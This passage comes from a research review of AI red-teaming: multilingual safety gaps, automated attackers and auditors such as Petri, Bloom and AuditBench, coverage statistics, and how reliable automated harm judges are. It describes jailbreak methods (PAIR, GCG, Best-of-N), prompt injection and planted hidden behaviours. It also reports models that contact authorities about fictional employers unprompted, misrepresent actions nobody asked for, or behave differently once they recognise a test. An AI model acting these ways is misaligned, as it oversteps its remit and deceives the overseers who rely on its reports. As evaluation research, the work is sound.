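People and automated tools therefore both have blind spots, but some researchers think one of the tools' blind spots is different in kind. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher, argues that automation can search a threat model but cannot add to it. Gaikwad accepts that automated attackers outperform people on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests. But a benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list of harms, not whether the list is complete.

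The argument is that a list of harms reflects the people who wrote it, today usually English speakers who assume US or British law and Western institutions. Tests built from that list rarely reveal harms it leaves out, and searching harder does not help, because recognising a missing harm usually takes familiarity with the place where it occurs. Gaikwad calls the result the threat-model coverage gap, the difference between the people and settings a test was designed for and those the system reaches.

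Gaikwad draws precedents from two older fields, including cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, deployment mistakes or human procedures, while hardly any involved breaking the codes. Researchers from other backgrounds later found more attacks, such as working out a secret key from how long a device takes or how much current it draws. According to Gaikwad, automated code-breaking improved throughout this period but produced none of these attacks.

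A medical precedent is the pulse oximeter, which estimates how much oxygen is in a patient's blood. Most of the people used to calibrate it had light skin. A 2020 study found that it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it included, but it didn't reveal the device's errors in other patients.

These cases show that a competent test can miss a serious problem outside its scope. They are less conclusive about the remedy, because finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Researchers had documented the effect of skin colour on oximeters by 2005, but no fix followed. Gaikwad partly accepts this, noting that change in both fields required new venues, funding and mandates as well as goodwill.

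The comparison with code-breaking also fits older tools better than newer ones. A program that searches for mathematical weaknesses contains no information about electric currents, whereas a language model has learned from texts on hardware, fraud and medicine. The model may still miss what a local person would notice, but for a different reason.

### A test in six languages

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The 100 requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests in English. One program translated them into five other languages, and another labelled each of the model's answers safe or unsafe. The test took about two hours on a consumer computer.

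Gaikwad left out 25 requests about copyright because they measured the model's ability more than its safety. For example, the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Of the remaining 75 requests, 50 were standard and 25 were "contextual", meaning they came with a passage of background text.

| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 standard requests | Unsafe answers to 25 contextual requests | Total out of 75 |
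|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise about 0.13% of the time. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, though they all came from translations of the same 75 requests. When each language is compared with English separately, the probability of such a gap is still only about 0.3% to 3%.

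Errors by the automated judge are harder to rule out. Even if the model had answered everything safely, a judge that wrongly flagged about one in eleven answers in the other languages, and none in English, would have produced the same result. Gaikwad did not check for this. No Yoruba speaker read the six contextual answers in Yoruba that the judge labelled unsafe.

Gaikwad partly checked the translations by keeping only those on which two translation programs roughly agreed. This changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad suggests treating the results as a lower bound, because requests properly adapted to each culture might cause more failures than machine-translated ones. That is plausible, but the judge's mistakes could also mean that the true rates are lower than reported.

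A person decided that the English test might be inadequate and chose the languages, and software did nearly everything else. The experiment kept HarmBench's list of harms, so it found known harms in new settings. In terms of the three levels described earlier, it widened the range of examples without adding an issue. It supports the claim that English tests miss failures, but it can't show that software is unable to identify a missing type of harm.

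### Three ways the argument could fail

Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument. The experiment bears on one of them, that the harms missed by English tests are spread evenly across languages and legal systems. The results suggest that they are spread unevenly, subject to the doubts about the judge. But all five languages probably had much less training data than English, and the experiment included no French, German or Japanese. It therefore cannot distinguish a Western bias in the list of harms from a shortage of safety training in some languages.

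The gap would also close, without any new testers, if developers learned of failures after release and fixed them equally quickly in every language. Gaikwad thinks such fixes have already helped and points to a 2023 study in which GPT-4 gave harmful answers 79% of the time when prompted in other languages. The fall from 79% to 9.3% is weak evidence of progress, because the two figures come from different models and tests.

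Gaikwad expects the remaining gap to persist because public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news. This is a good reason to distrust the databases, but developers also receive complaints directly from users, and little is publicly known about which languages those complaints are in.

The remaining condition is central to the dispute. The argument would fail if an automated attacker, working from an English-centred list, found harms specific to non-Western settings as often as local testers did. Gaikwad reports no such comparison, and the evidence offered instead is indirect. An automated method that held longer conversations in other languages found up to 195% more failures than single English questions did, though this changed both the language and the length of the conversation. African specialists also wrote test questions that revealed problems English benchmarks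 had missed. Both results show that the tests needed widening, but not that only people could have widened them.

This condition, as worded, can also be avoided, because an attacker model need not stay within the list it receives. A company could ask a capable model which harms are missing for shoppers in Lagos or Manila, and then test for those. If the answers were good, Gaikwad's third step might still hold for searches of fixed lists, but it would no longer show that outside testers are necessary.

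### Can software find failures that nobody listed?

Software can find new attacks. OpenAI trained an automated attacker against the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas and reports that it can discover novel, realistic prompt injections from start to finish. TechInformed reported that this testing had uncovered a new class of prompt injection attacks. OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, outperformed human testers in environments specified in advance. But all of this work looked for a general kind of failure that was already known, in which the agent obeys an attacker instead of its user.

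Tools for open-ended auditing come closer to answering the objection. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which people write short "seed instructions" describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the users and the software tools, and adapts to what the target model does. A judge model scores each conversation on qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying ones.

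In a first trial of Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds, some models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies where they worked. Anthropic had seen this behaviour before. The researchers varied the scenario to find its causes, and some models still tried to report companies whose supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. Petri made these variations easy to run, but people chose which factors to vary.

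People also still do much of the work of widening the search. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and recommends drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues to write more. People make some discoveries by reading the results. When the team looked into Grok 4's high score for deceiving users, they found that the model often took actions nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned.

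An automated auditor can miss failures when its tests seem artificial, because some targets recognise that they are being tested and behave more carefully. The Petri team rewrote its seeds and added a filter for implausible messages, which together reduced signs that Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47%. But the changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets overlooked them, so a low failure rate may mean either that a target declined to misbehave or that it didn't notice the opportunity.

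*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool to Petri, measures how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher has named, so it is less likely to find unexpected ones. One model writes scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, another acts them out with the target, and a judge scores the results. Bloom also passes background information between stages, partly to prevent the testing models from refusing. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover behaviours and Bloom to measure them. Anthropic has since combined the two tools and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

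Bloom's tests also show that automated testers have their own biases. When the researchers had different models write political questions, Grok 4 produced more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5 produced mostly neutral ones. In another test, the researchers instructed a target model to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. GPT-5 barely elicited this behavior when it played the user, although other models elicited it easily. Gaikwad's first step therefore applies to software too, because a list of harms written by a model will partly reflect that model. Using several different models might help, but only where they don't share the same gaps.

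More direct evidence comes from models with planted faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained hidden behaviours into 56 models and built an agent that investigates them with a set of auditing tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target, another sign that variety matters. Success depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. The agent found behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from synthetic documents than in those that had learned them from demonstrations, and further training not to confess made them harder still to find. The agent's successes show that software can uncover some behaviours without a person guiding each step. But people chose what to plant, so the benchmark cannot show how well the agent would do with a harm its designers had not thought of.

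Kane, Jiao and colleagues (November 2026) point out in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that audits can miss behaviours that appear only in situations the auditor did not anticipate. With their method, the auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but still has to suspect it and supply examples. The method trains a limited share of a model's internal settings on these examples. The results can distinguish a model that already hides the behaviour from one that doesn't, even if the two seem identical in conversation. The method worked on models with planted behaviours and also found some that had arisen naturally in open-weight models. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

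Gaikwad's claim is therefore too strong if it means that software can never go beyond the list it is given. Models already propose goals, invent situations and discover attacks that nobody wrote down. There is less evidence that they can identify new types of harm, and none of these studies tested whether they can do so for communities that their training data covers poorly. Gaikwad suggests separately scoring how efficiently a method searches a stated list and how quickly it adds harms that nobody had catalogued. To test the second ability directly, researchers could give Yoruba-speaking testers and a leading model the same product, ask both for harms missing from the existing list, and have other Yoruba speakers judge the proposals without knowing which came from the model.

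## How can coverage be measured, and how do instructions limit it?

According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the main aim of red teaming in practice is to get a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Without a full list of possible harms, testers measure something narrower, such as how many items on a given list their tests cover or how much the tests differ from one another. These measures can give conflicting results for the same set of tests.

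### Categories and grids

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of categories in which the tests found at least one failure. Wei and colleagues scored their search this way across its six categories. If the owner of the garden shop lists five possible harms and the tests find failures in four of them, coverage is 80%, regardless of how many failures they find in each.

A category without failures lowers the score on this measure equally whether the chatbot passed a thousand tests or nobody ran any, so it is better to report the number of tests and the number of failures in each category separately. The measure also counts a whole category as covered after one failure, so a single wrong answer about a kettle would be enough to cover "misleading customers about their rights".

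*AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for prompt injection, partly deals with this by calculating coverage at several levels of a taxonomy, from broad families of technique down to specific ones. The attacker builds its messages from the same taxonomy, which could inflate its score, so the researchers label every successful attack afterwards from its text alone. A planned technique counts only if it appears in the text. They also compare attackers at equal numbers of successes, because a larger sample usually contains more techniques.

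A grid is stricter because it combines several lists. If the shop's owner lists four harms, five situations and six attack methods, the grid has 120 cells. Six well-chosen tests can include every harm, situation and method, so a team that reported the three lists separately could claim full coverage, but those tests fill only 5% of the cells.

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into a grid of four attacker goals by six kinds of defence that the attacks get around. Three major public benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most six of the grid's 24 cells. None of the three tests attacks that disrupt a service, for example by running up its costs, although some published attacks of this kind increase the amount of text involved 46-fold.

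The result depends on how people draw and fill the grid. Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks don't overlap, but they place InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells of their own table. One of these cells, the theft of information through hidden instructions, contains no attacks in their taxonomy. Two people who sorted the same 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86% of them. The count also gives every cell equal weight, though one cell contains 125 types of attack and another contains one.

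### Spread in an embedding space

An embedding, which Beutel and colleagues used to compare the meanings of attacks, is a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with many dimensions. Cosine distance, the usual measure of how far apart two texts are, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source testing framework, measures diversity as the average cosine distance between all pairs of successful attacks.

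This measure needs no agreed categories, but it doesn't show how prompts differ. A poem and a legal letter about the same refund may be far apart, while plainly worded questions about a refund and a warranty may be close together. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that spread in an embedding space doesn't guarantee variety in attack style or type of risk. *RedTopic* (2025) describes a method that rewarded variety in words and sentences but still produced prompts on a narrow range of topics.

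An average can also hide clusters. If a set of 100 attacks contains 50 copies each of two messages that are 0.8 apart, the average distance between attacks is about 0.4, roughly the same as for 100 different messages that are each 0.4 from every other.

### Why a high success rate can go with poor coverage

Beutel and colleagues' experiments showed that an attacker can reach a high success rate by repeating one trick. *RedTopic* reports that existing methods with higher success rates tended to cover fewer topics. Variety in words and sentences had little relation to success, so a team that measured only this variety could miss narrow topic coverage.

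In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked the narrowing during training. Tava trained an attacker model and a target in alternation for 12 rounds and rewarded the attacker only for success. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava compared the average distance among those eight attacks with the average at the start of training.

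In three runs, the spread fell to 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting value. The attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original target rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. A checklist of requests would not have shown the narrowing, because the attacker still produced valid attacks for every request on it.

In two of the runs the spread first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, and no run met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity until the final check. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the exact figures less reliable. Tava also did not compare the results with those of an attacker trained on a different reward, so the experiment shows that success and narrowing can occur together, but not that rewarding success alone caused the narrowing.

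### What a clean result allows

The measures so far describe tests that somebody has already run. With some assumptions, statistics can also estimate what further testing would find.

If *n* independent tests all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n*. This is because, when each test has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. In Gaikwad's multilingual probe, the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but that result still allows a failure rate of up to about 4%.

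Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even then, a shop chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month could fail in 100 of them.

The upper bound is reliable only if the tests are independent and the judge detects every failure. If the 75 tests were rewordings of five questions, and the chatbot always treated rewordings alike, there would be only five independent tests and the bound would be 45%. If the judge detected only half of all failures, the bound would double to about 8%. The tests must also resemble the messages the system will receive. Three thousand ordinary customer questions reveal little about how the system would respond to someone who keeps trying tricks until one works.

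### Failures seen only once

When the tests do find failures, the Good–Turing method can estimate how often further testing would turn up new types of failure. It uses only the number of recorded failures and the number of types that appear exactly once.

Suppose the shop's testers record 500 failures, and 25 of them are the only example of their type. Then an estimated 5% (25/500) of further failures from the same process will be of new types. To see why, suppose we remove one of the 500 at random and treat it as the next failure. It would be of a new type only if none of the other 499 shared its type, which is true of 25 of the 500.

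At that rate, the testers should expect a new type after about 20 more failures. If the first 500 failures took 10,000 attempts, that means about 400 more attempts. The 5% is a share of future failures, so the testers can't tell from it whether they are missing three fairly common types or three hundred very rare ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out a mathematical guarantee for the method, but the guarantee is loose for small samples. With 500 independent failures, it is only that the estimate is within about 23 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence. The error is usually much smaller, but tightening the guarantee to about 2 points would take 50,000 failures.

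How testers sort failures may matter more than the sample size. If they treat "wrong about kettles" and "wrong about toasters" as separate types, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Inconsistent names have the same effect. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known attack under 29 names, and a careless tester would count some of those names as new discoveries. False alarms can also look like rare types. Snyk, a company that sells a code scanner, notes that language models reviewing code can give different results from run to run and report problems only loosely related to the one in question.

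The estimate applies only to further attacks from the same process. An attacker model that keeps repeating one trick will produce few types that appear only once, so the estimate will fall towards zero. That would be correct for this attacker, which is unlikely to find anything new, but it would be no evidence that the chatbot has few other faults.

### Lessons from software fuzzing

Software testers have used these statistics for years in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a naturalist's survey, with each kind of program behaviour as a species. The Good–Turing method then estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared so far, the same figure is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes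 one, because that error would be a new species. *STADS* limits this claim to errors within the fuzzer's search space.

Related methods estimate how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach, but their accuracy is uncertain because nobody knows the right answer for a large real program. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) proposed testing 12 such methods on artificial programs whose reachable parts are known in advance. For real programs, they planned to check whether the estimate stays the same, as it should, when they group the same inputs into longer or shorter periods. They published this plan before having results.

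Coverage is harder to measure in red teaming than in fuzzing. A fuzzer can at least count the lines of code it has reached, and an analysis of the program can put a rough upper limit on how many it could reach. There is no comparable count of everything a chatbot might say to a customer.

Fewer examples involve language models, and some of those address problems other than finding harmful behaviour. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for instance, adapts Good–Turing to facts in training data. The examples closest to red teaming use a method that compares two or more searches.

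### The overlap between people and tools

Capture–recapture comes from counting animals. A biologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then checks how many fish in a second catch are marked. Testers can compare the findings of people and automated tools in the same way.

Suppose people find 40 types of failure and tools find 60, with 12 types in both lists. The tools found 12 of the people's 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all types, then their 60 implies a total of 200:

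40 × 60 / 12 = 200

Together, people and tools have found 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 types of failure, which leaves an estimated 112 unseen. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 191, with a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265. Even this wide range assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that tools are equally likely to find a failure whether or not people find it.

The two invented cases below show what happens when the findings of people and tools are not independent. In each case, people find 40 types, tools find 60, and 12 types are in both sets, so the estimate is 200.

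| Case | Type of failure | Number that exist | People find | Tools find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different strengths | Needs local knowledge | 60 | 36 | 15 | 9 |
| | Needs many attempts | 60 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Shared weaknesses | Easy to find | 90 | 33 | 30 | 11 |
| | Hard to find | 210 | 7 | 30 | 1 |

When people and tools have different strengths, their findings overlap little because each misses what the other finds easily. This small overlap makes the formula overestimate the number of undiscovered failures. It estimates a total of 200 types when there are actually 120, of which only 32 are undiscovered.

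When both mostly find the easy failures, the overlap is large relative to the number of failures that exist, so the estimate is too low. In this case, the true total is 300 and the estimate is 100 below it. A team can't tell from the counts alone which case it is in.

Both patterns are realistic. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found all the database-injection flaws that Snyk's scanner had listed, but only 8% of the missing limits on resource use. People and red-teaming tools also have different strengths, which raises the estimate. But they often work from the same list of harms, in the same language, and miss the same difficult cases, which lowers it. It is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger.

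Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log, and checked the estimates against a separate ledger that held the true number. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. When the method used just those two, the 95% range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by about 54 actions on average, out of 316 to 353.

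Theodoro then added a different kind of record, the final state of the system, which misses actions for other reasons. The range now contained the true value in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the runs Theodoro excluded for technical faults count as misses. In other tests the method failed without any warning in its output. Adding a second automated attacker similar to the first would therefore probably help less than adding a method with different weaknesses.

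The estimate also depends on accurate matching, because someone must decide whether a person's report and a tool's report describe the same failure. A strict reader who accepts only six of the 12 matches would double the estimate to 400, and a generous reader who finds 24 would halve it to 100. Theodoro's estimates became less reliable when software matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, and red-team findings have no such identifiers.

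Theodoro mentions two uses of the method with language models. One estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is, treating each way of looking at the application as a separate catch. The other uses several language models as judges to count labelling errors, but its ranges were too wide to improve on a simple count.

### Harms outside the threat model

None of these estimates accounts for harms that the tests could not have recorded. In the earlier example, a shop chatbot gives fuller help to customers who write in polished English, but the judge passes every reply because each one is accurate.

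Three thousand such replies would count as three thousand clean tests and lower the upper bound to 0.1%. Good–Turing would not count the unequal treatment as a future type, because the process that produced the earlier failures never labels it a failure. Capture–recapture would also miss it, because neither people nor tools could have listed it.

Someone therefore has to change what the testers look for, and the most direct way to do that is to change their instructions.

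### What instructions ask for

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. It identified thirteen ways the instructions and conditions varied, including the length of the text, the testers' expertise, the time allowed and the rewards. One exercise asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words.

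People and models also received different kinds of instructions. Instructions for people usually began with an objective and often added rules about what not to do. Models were typically assigned a role, such as expert red teamer, and often told that no ethical limits applied. Testers in two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may therefore receive almost entirely different instructions.

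To test whether this matters, the researchers took five real instructions from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one for three areas of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the area, the next named loss of life, and the most specific emphasised instructions for making the poison ricin.

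This produced 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them with a standard automated method. The researchers sent the attacks to five target models, making 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results. A single automated judge scored the answers. The table shows the share of usable attempts that succeeded.

| Feature of the instruction | Success rate |
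|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named in more detail | 16.1% |
| Harm named very specifically | 17.3% |
| Short text | 18.0% |
| Medium-length text | 14.9% |
| Long text | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The averages for specificity combine different patterns. For autonomy and physical harm, attack success fell steadily as the instruction became more specific. Only for psychological harm did it rise again, from 16.0% at the middle level to 22.7% at the most specific. Attacks on the largest target, GLM-5.2, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instruction named physical harm in general, but only about 5% of the time at the two more specific levels. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals.

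The evidence on specificity is the strongest because the researchers deliberately varied how specific the instructions were. Whether an instruction had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original instructions it came from, so those comparisons are between a few documents that also differ in other ways. The effect of definitions also has the weakest statistical support. The effect of length is similarly hard to separate from other differences, and the ranking of short and long texts reverses after adjusting for the other factors.

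Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision. Their success rates support this only indirectly, because the rates count successful attacks, not the different kinds of harm they revealed. For example, adding examples might give the attacker a pattern to copy, which would raise the success rate but reduce the variety of what it finds. The conclusion also rests partly on logic, since an exercise whose instructions name physical harm can't show that psychological harm is absent.

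The effects were also modest. In the researchers' statistical model, the four features of the instructions accounted for about 6% of the variation in success. Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model.

The main limitation is that the simulated testers were models following instructions written for people. Feffer and colleagues chose such instructions because those written for models are tied to particular software and hard to change one feature at a time. They found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as a target, but no people took part. A definition of harm might make a model refuse the task, lowering its success, but help a person recognise a failure. People can also ask what an instruction means, or ignore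 it when they notice something more worrying.

Even so, rewriting instructions takes little effort compared with building a better attacker. A company could give some testers broad instructions and others specific ones, then check whether the two groups find different types of failure. It could also generate instructions from the empty cells of a grid, which is related to the STAR method discussed later.

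Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or describing them along the thirteen dimensions if the exact words would be dangerous to release. Gaikwad wants every benchmark to come with a list of the languages, legal systems and settings it leaves out. For the shop, a useful report would give the exact request the testers received and the number of tests in each cell of the grid, including cells with none.

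## When can an automated judge be trusted to decide that an answer is harmful?

The success rates and coverage estimates in the previous sections all depend on failures being recognised. In automated red teaming, a language model usually judges the answers, because few teams can afford to have people read 20,000 of them. Testers can trust this judge when software can confirm the outcome, or when people have recently read samples of both the answers it flagged and those it passed in the same test. An agreement rate from someone else's study is much weaker evidence, because published rates range from roughly 50% to 98% and depend heavily on which answers the researchers checked.

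### How a judge reaches a verdict

Most automated judges receive the original request, the target's answer and a rubric (written grading instructions), and return a label or a score. Some are general-purpose models, and others have had extra training on answers that people labelled. If the judge returns a score, the testers choose a threshold above which an answer counts as harmful.

A judge can make a target look more dangerous than it is by flagging harmless answers, or safer than it is by passing harmful ones. Suppose a customer asks the garden shop's chatbot how to get a refund for a kettle they broke on purpose, and the chatbot refuses and explains how the warranty works. A judge that reacts to the topic may raise a false alarm. If the chatbot tells an honest customer, in a friendly tone, that faulty kettles cannot be returned, a judge that relies on hostile language to detect harm may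 miss it.

Raising the threshold for calling an answer harmful usually reduces false alarms but causes the judge to miss more harmful answers. *RASET* (2026) compares several judges with the majority votes of three people on 150 answers. Some judges raised false alarms because they counted garbled or useless text as a successful attack. A version that required the top quality score raised no false alarms, but it missed harmful answers that weren't as detailed as possible. The choice of judge can also change the result. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the attack success rates from two recent judges differed by about 30% for the same two models.

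### How a search exploits its judge

The automated loop described earlier keeps the messages that drew the highest-scoring answers. With a perfect judge, these answers would be the most harmful ones, but a real judge also gives some harmless answers a high score, and the loop keeps the messages that drew those too.

Making many tries can be enough to produce a false success. In an attack called Best-of-N, software sends many randomly altered copies of a request and counts a success if the judge flags any of the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) allowed up to 10,000 tries per request. Suppose the target never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Over 10,000 tries, the judge would raise about ten false alarms, and the chance of at least one, which is enough for the testers to record a successful attack, is above 99.99%.

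A judge is harder to trust when its score guides the attacker's next attempt, because the attacker can learn which kinds of answer the judge rates as more harmful than they are. Beutel and colleagues' attacker models, for example, mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), the same judge gives the attacker feedback during a conversation and decides at the end whether the attack succeeded. Overrating an answer's harm will therefore both mislead the search and inflate the reported result.

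A second judge for the final score helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. Nasr and colleagues took the more laborious precaution of checking all their attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited a weakness in the scoring.

### A test in which judges did little better than chance

Schwinn and colleagues carried out the largest of the human checks described here. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. They used five attack methods:

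- repeating the plain request;
- PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the request;
- GCG, which adds a computer-optimised string of characters;
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide the optimisation;
- Best-of-N.

The automated judge StrongREJECT scored every answer, and people then labelled only answers it had flagged. They rated each one from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful, a range that includes partial help with heavy caveats. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers, and paid workers labelled another 4,272.

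People labelled 1,437 of the answers flagged by StrongREJECT as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so they rejected nearly four in five of the flags they read. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 labels, and the paper notes that the higher ratings were rarer. One passage also gives the total as 6,442.

The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%, where random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy also varied with the target model. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model.

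A better threshold would not have solved the problem. Given a random harmful answer and a random harmless answer from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

Adding more judges would not have helped much either. For some requests, the judges nearly always agreed with one another and were usually wrong. On answers that three other judges had all misjudged, one judge was right only 17% of the time. A majority vote would repeat these shared mistakes. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, but a benchmark of easily judged requests may leave out subtler harms.

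These errors can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate by the judge's count but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies a similar correction. For one attack on one target, the success rate was 36.7% based on the judge's labels and 11.7% based on human labels.

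Schwinn and colleagues' near-chance result applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. That filter removed most of the obvious refusals, which any competent judge would mark as harmless, and kept the harmless answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, which other judges may also get wrong. Suppose a target gives 900 obvious refusals and 100 difficult answers. A judge that is right about all the refusals and 55% of the difficult answers is 95.5% accurate overall. The same judge could therefore score close to chance in a study that filtered answers this way and above 95% in one that did not.

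The study also provides very little evidence about missed harms, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT judged harmless. The study's correction can therefore lower a success rate but never raise it. People marked an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice, so the labels measure willingness to help. Answers that someone could use to do harm were probably rarer than answers labelled harmful.

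### Similar agreement, opposite errors

Four other studies report much higher agreement. In *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), three security researchers labelled 100 random answers from an automated search. In *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 500 answers from models that accept spoken requests, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025), two experts checked 270 answers to requests in English and Hausa, a West African language. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), staff at the safety research organisation FAR.AI labelled 600 answers about weapons and cyberattacks.

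| Study | Agreement with people | Flagged answers that were harmless | Passed answers that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 96% of flags, 100% of passes | 4% | 0% |
| Lin and colleagues | 90.8% | 43 of 226 (19%) | 3 of 274 (1%) |
| Timm and colleagues | 89.0% | about 8 of 196 (4%) | about 58 of 404 (14%) |
| Said and Sani | 86.7% | 10 of about 179 (6%) | 26 of about 91 (29%) |

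The approximate counts follow from the rates in the papers. The last three studies have nearly the same agreement rate, but Lin and colleagues' judge mostly raised false alarms, which makes a target look too dangerous, while the other two mostly missed harms, which makes it look too safe. The agreement rate does not show which kind of error a judge tends to make.

A judge's miss rate also depends on the denominator. Said and Sani report that their judge missed 9.6%, which is 26 harmful answers out of all 270 answers. Those 26 were about 13% of the harmful answers and 29% of the answers that the judge passed. Someone deciding whether to believe a "safe" verdict needs the 29% figure.

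In all 43 false alarms in Lin and colleagues' study, the model refused the request and then gave harmless information on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the crime. The judge seems to have flagged these answers because of their topic.

Timm and colleagues' system missed a third of the successful attacks in biology and 11% of those in cybersecurity, probably because its rule is strict. It flags an answer only if the answer scores well enough on three measures: compliance, relevance, and how many of the expected harmful details it contains. The rate of agreement between people and the judge may be slightly too high, because the team relabelled only the answers on which they disagreed, so any changed label raised the rate.

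Because of these misses, the study's main result, its counts of universal jailbreaks, is probably too low. Timm and colleagues call an attack technique a universal jailbreak if it gets a model to answer at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area. At the judge's average error rates, a technique would have to work on about 98% of the requests for the judge to count 75%. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

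### A judge that found nothing

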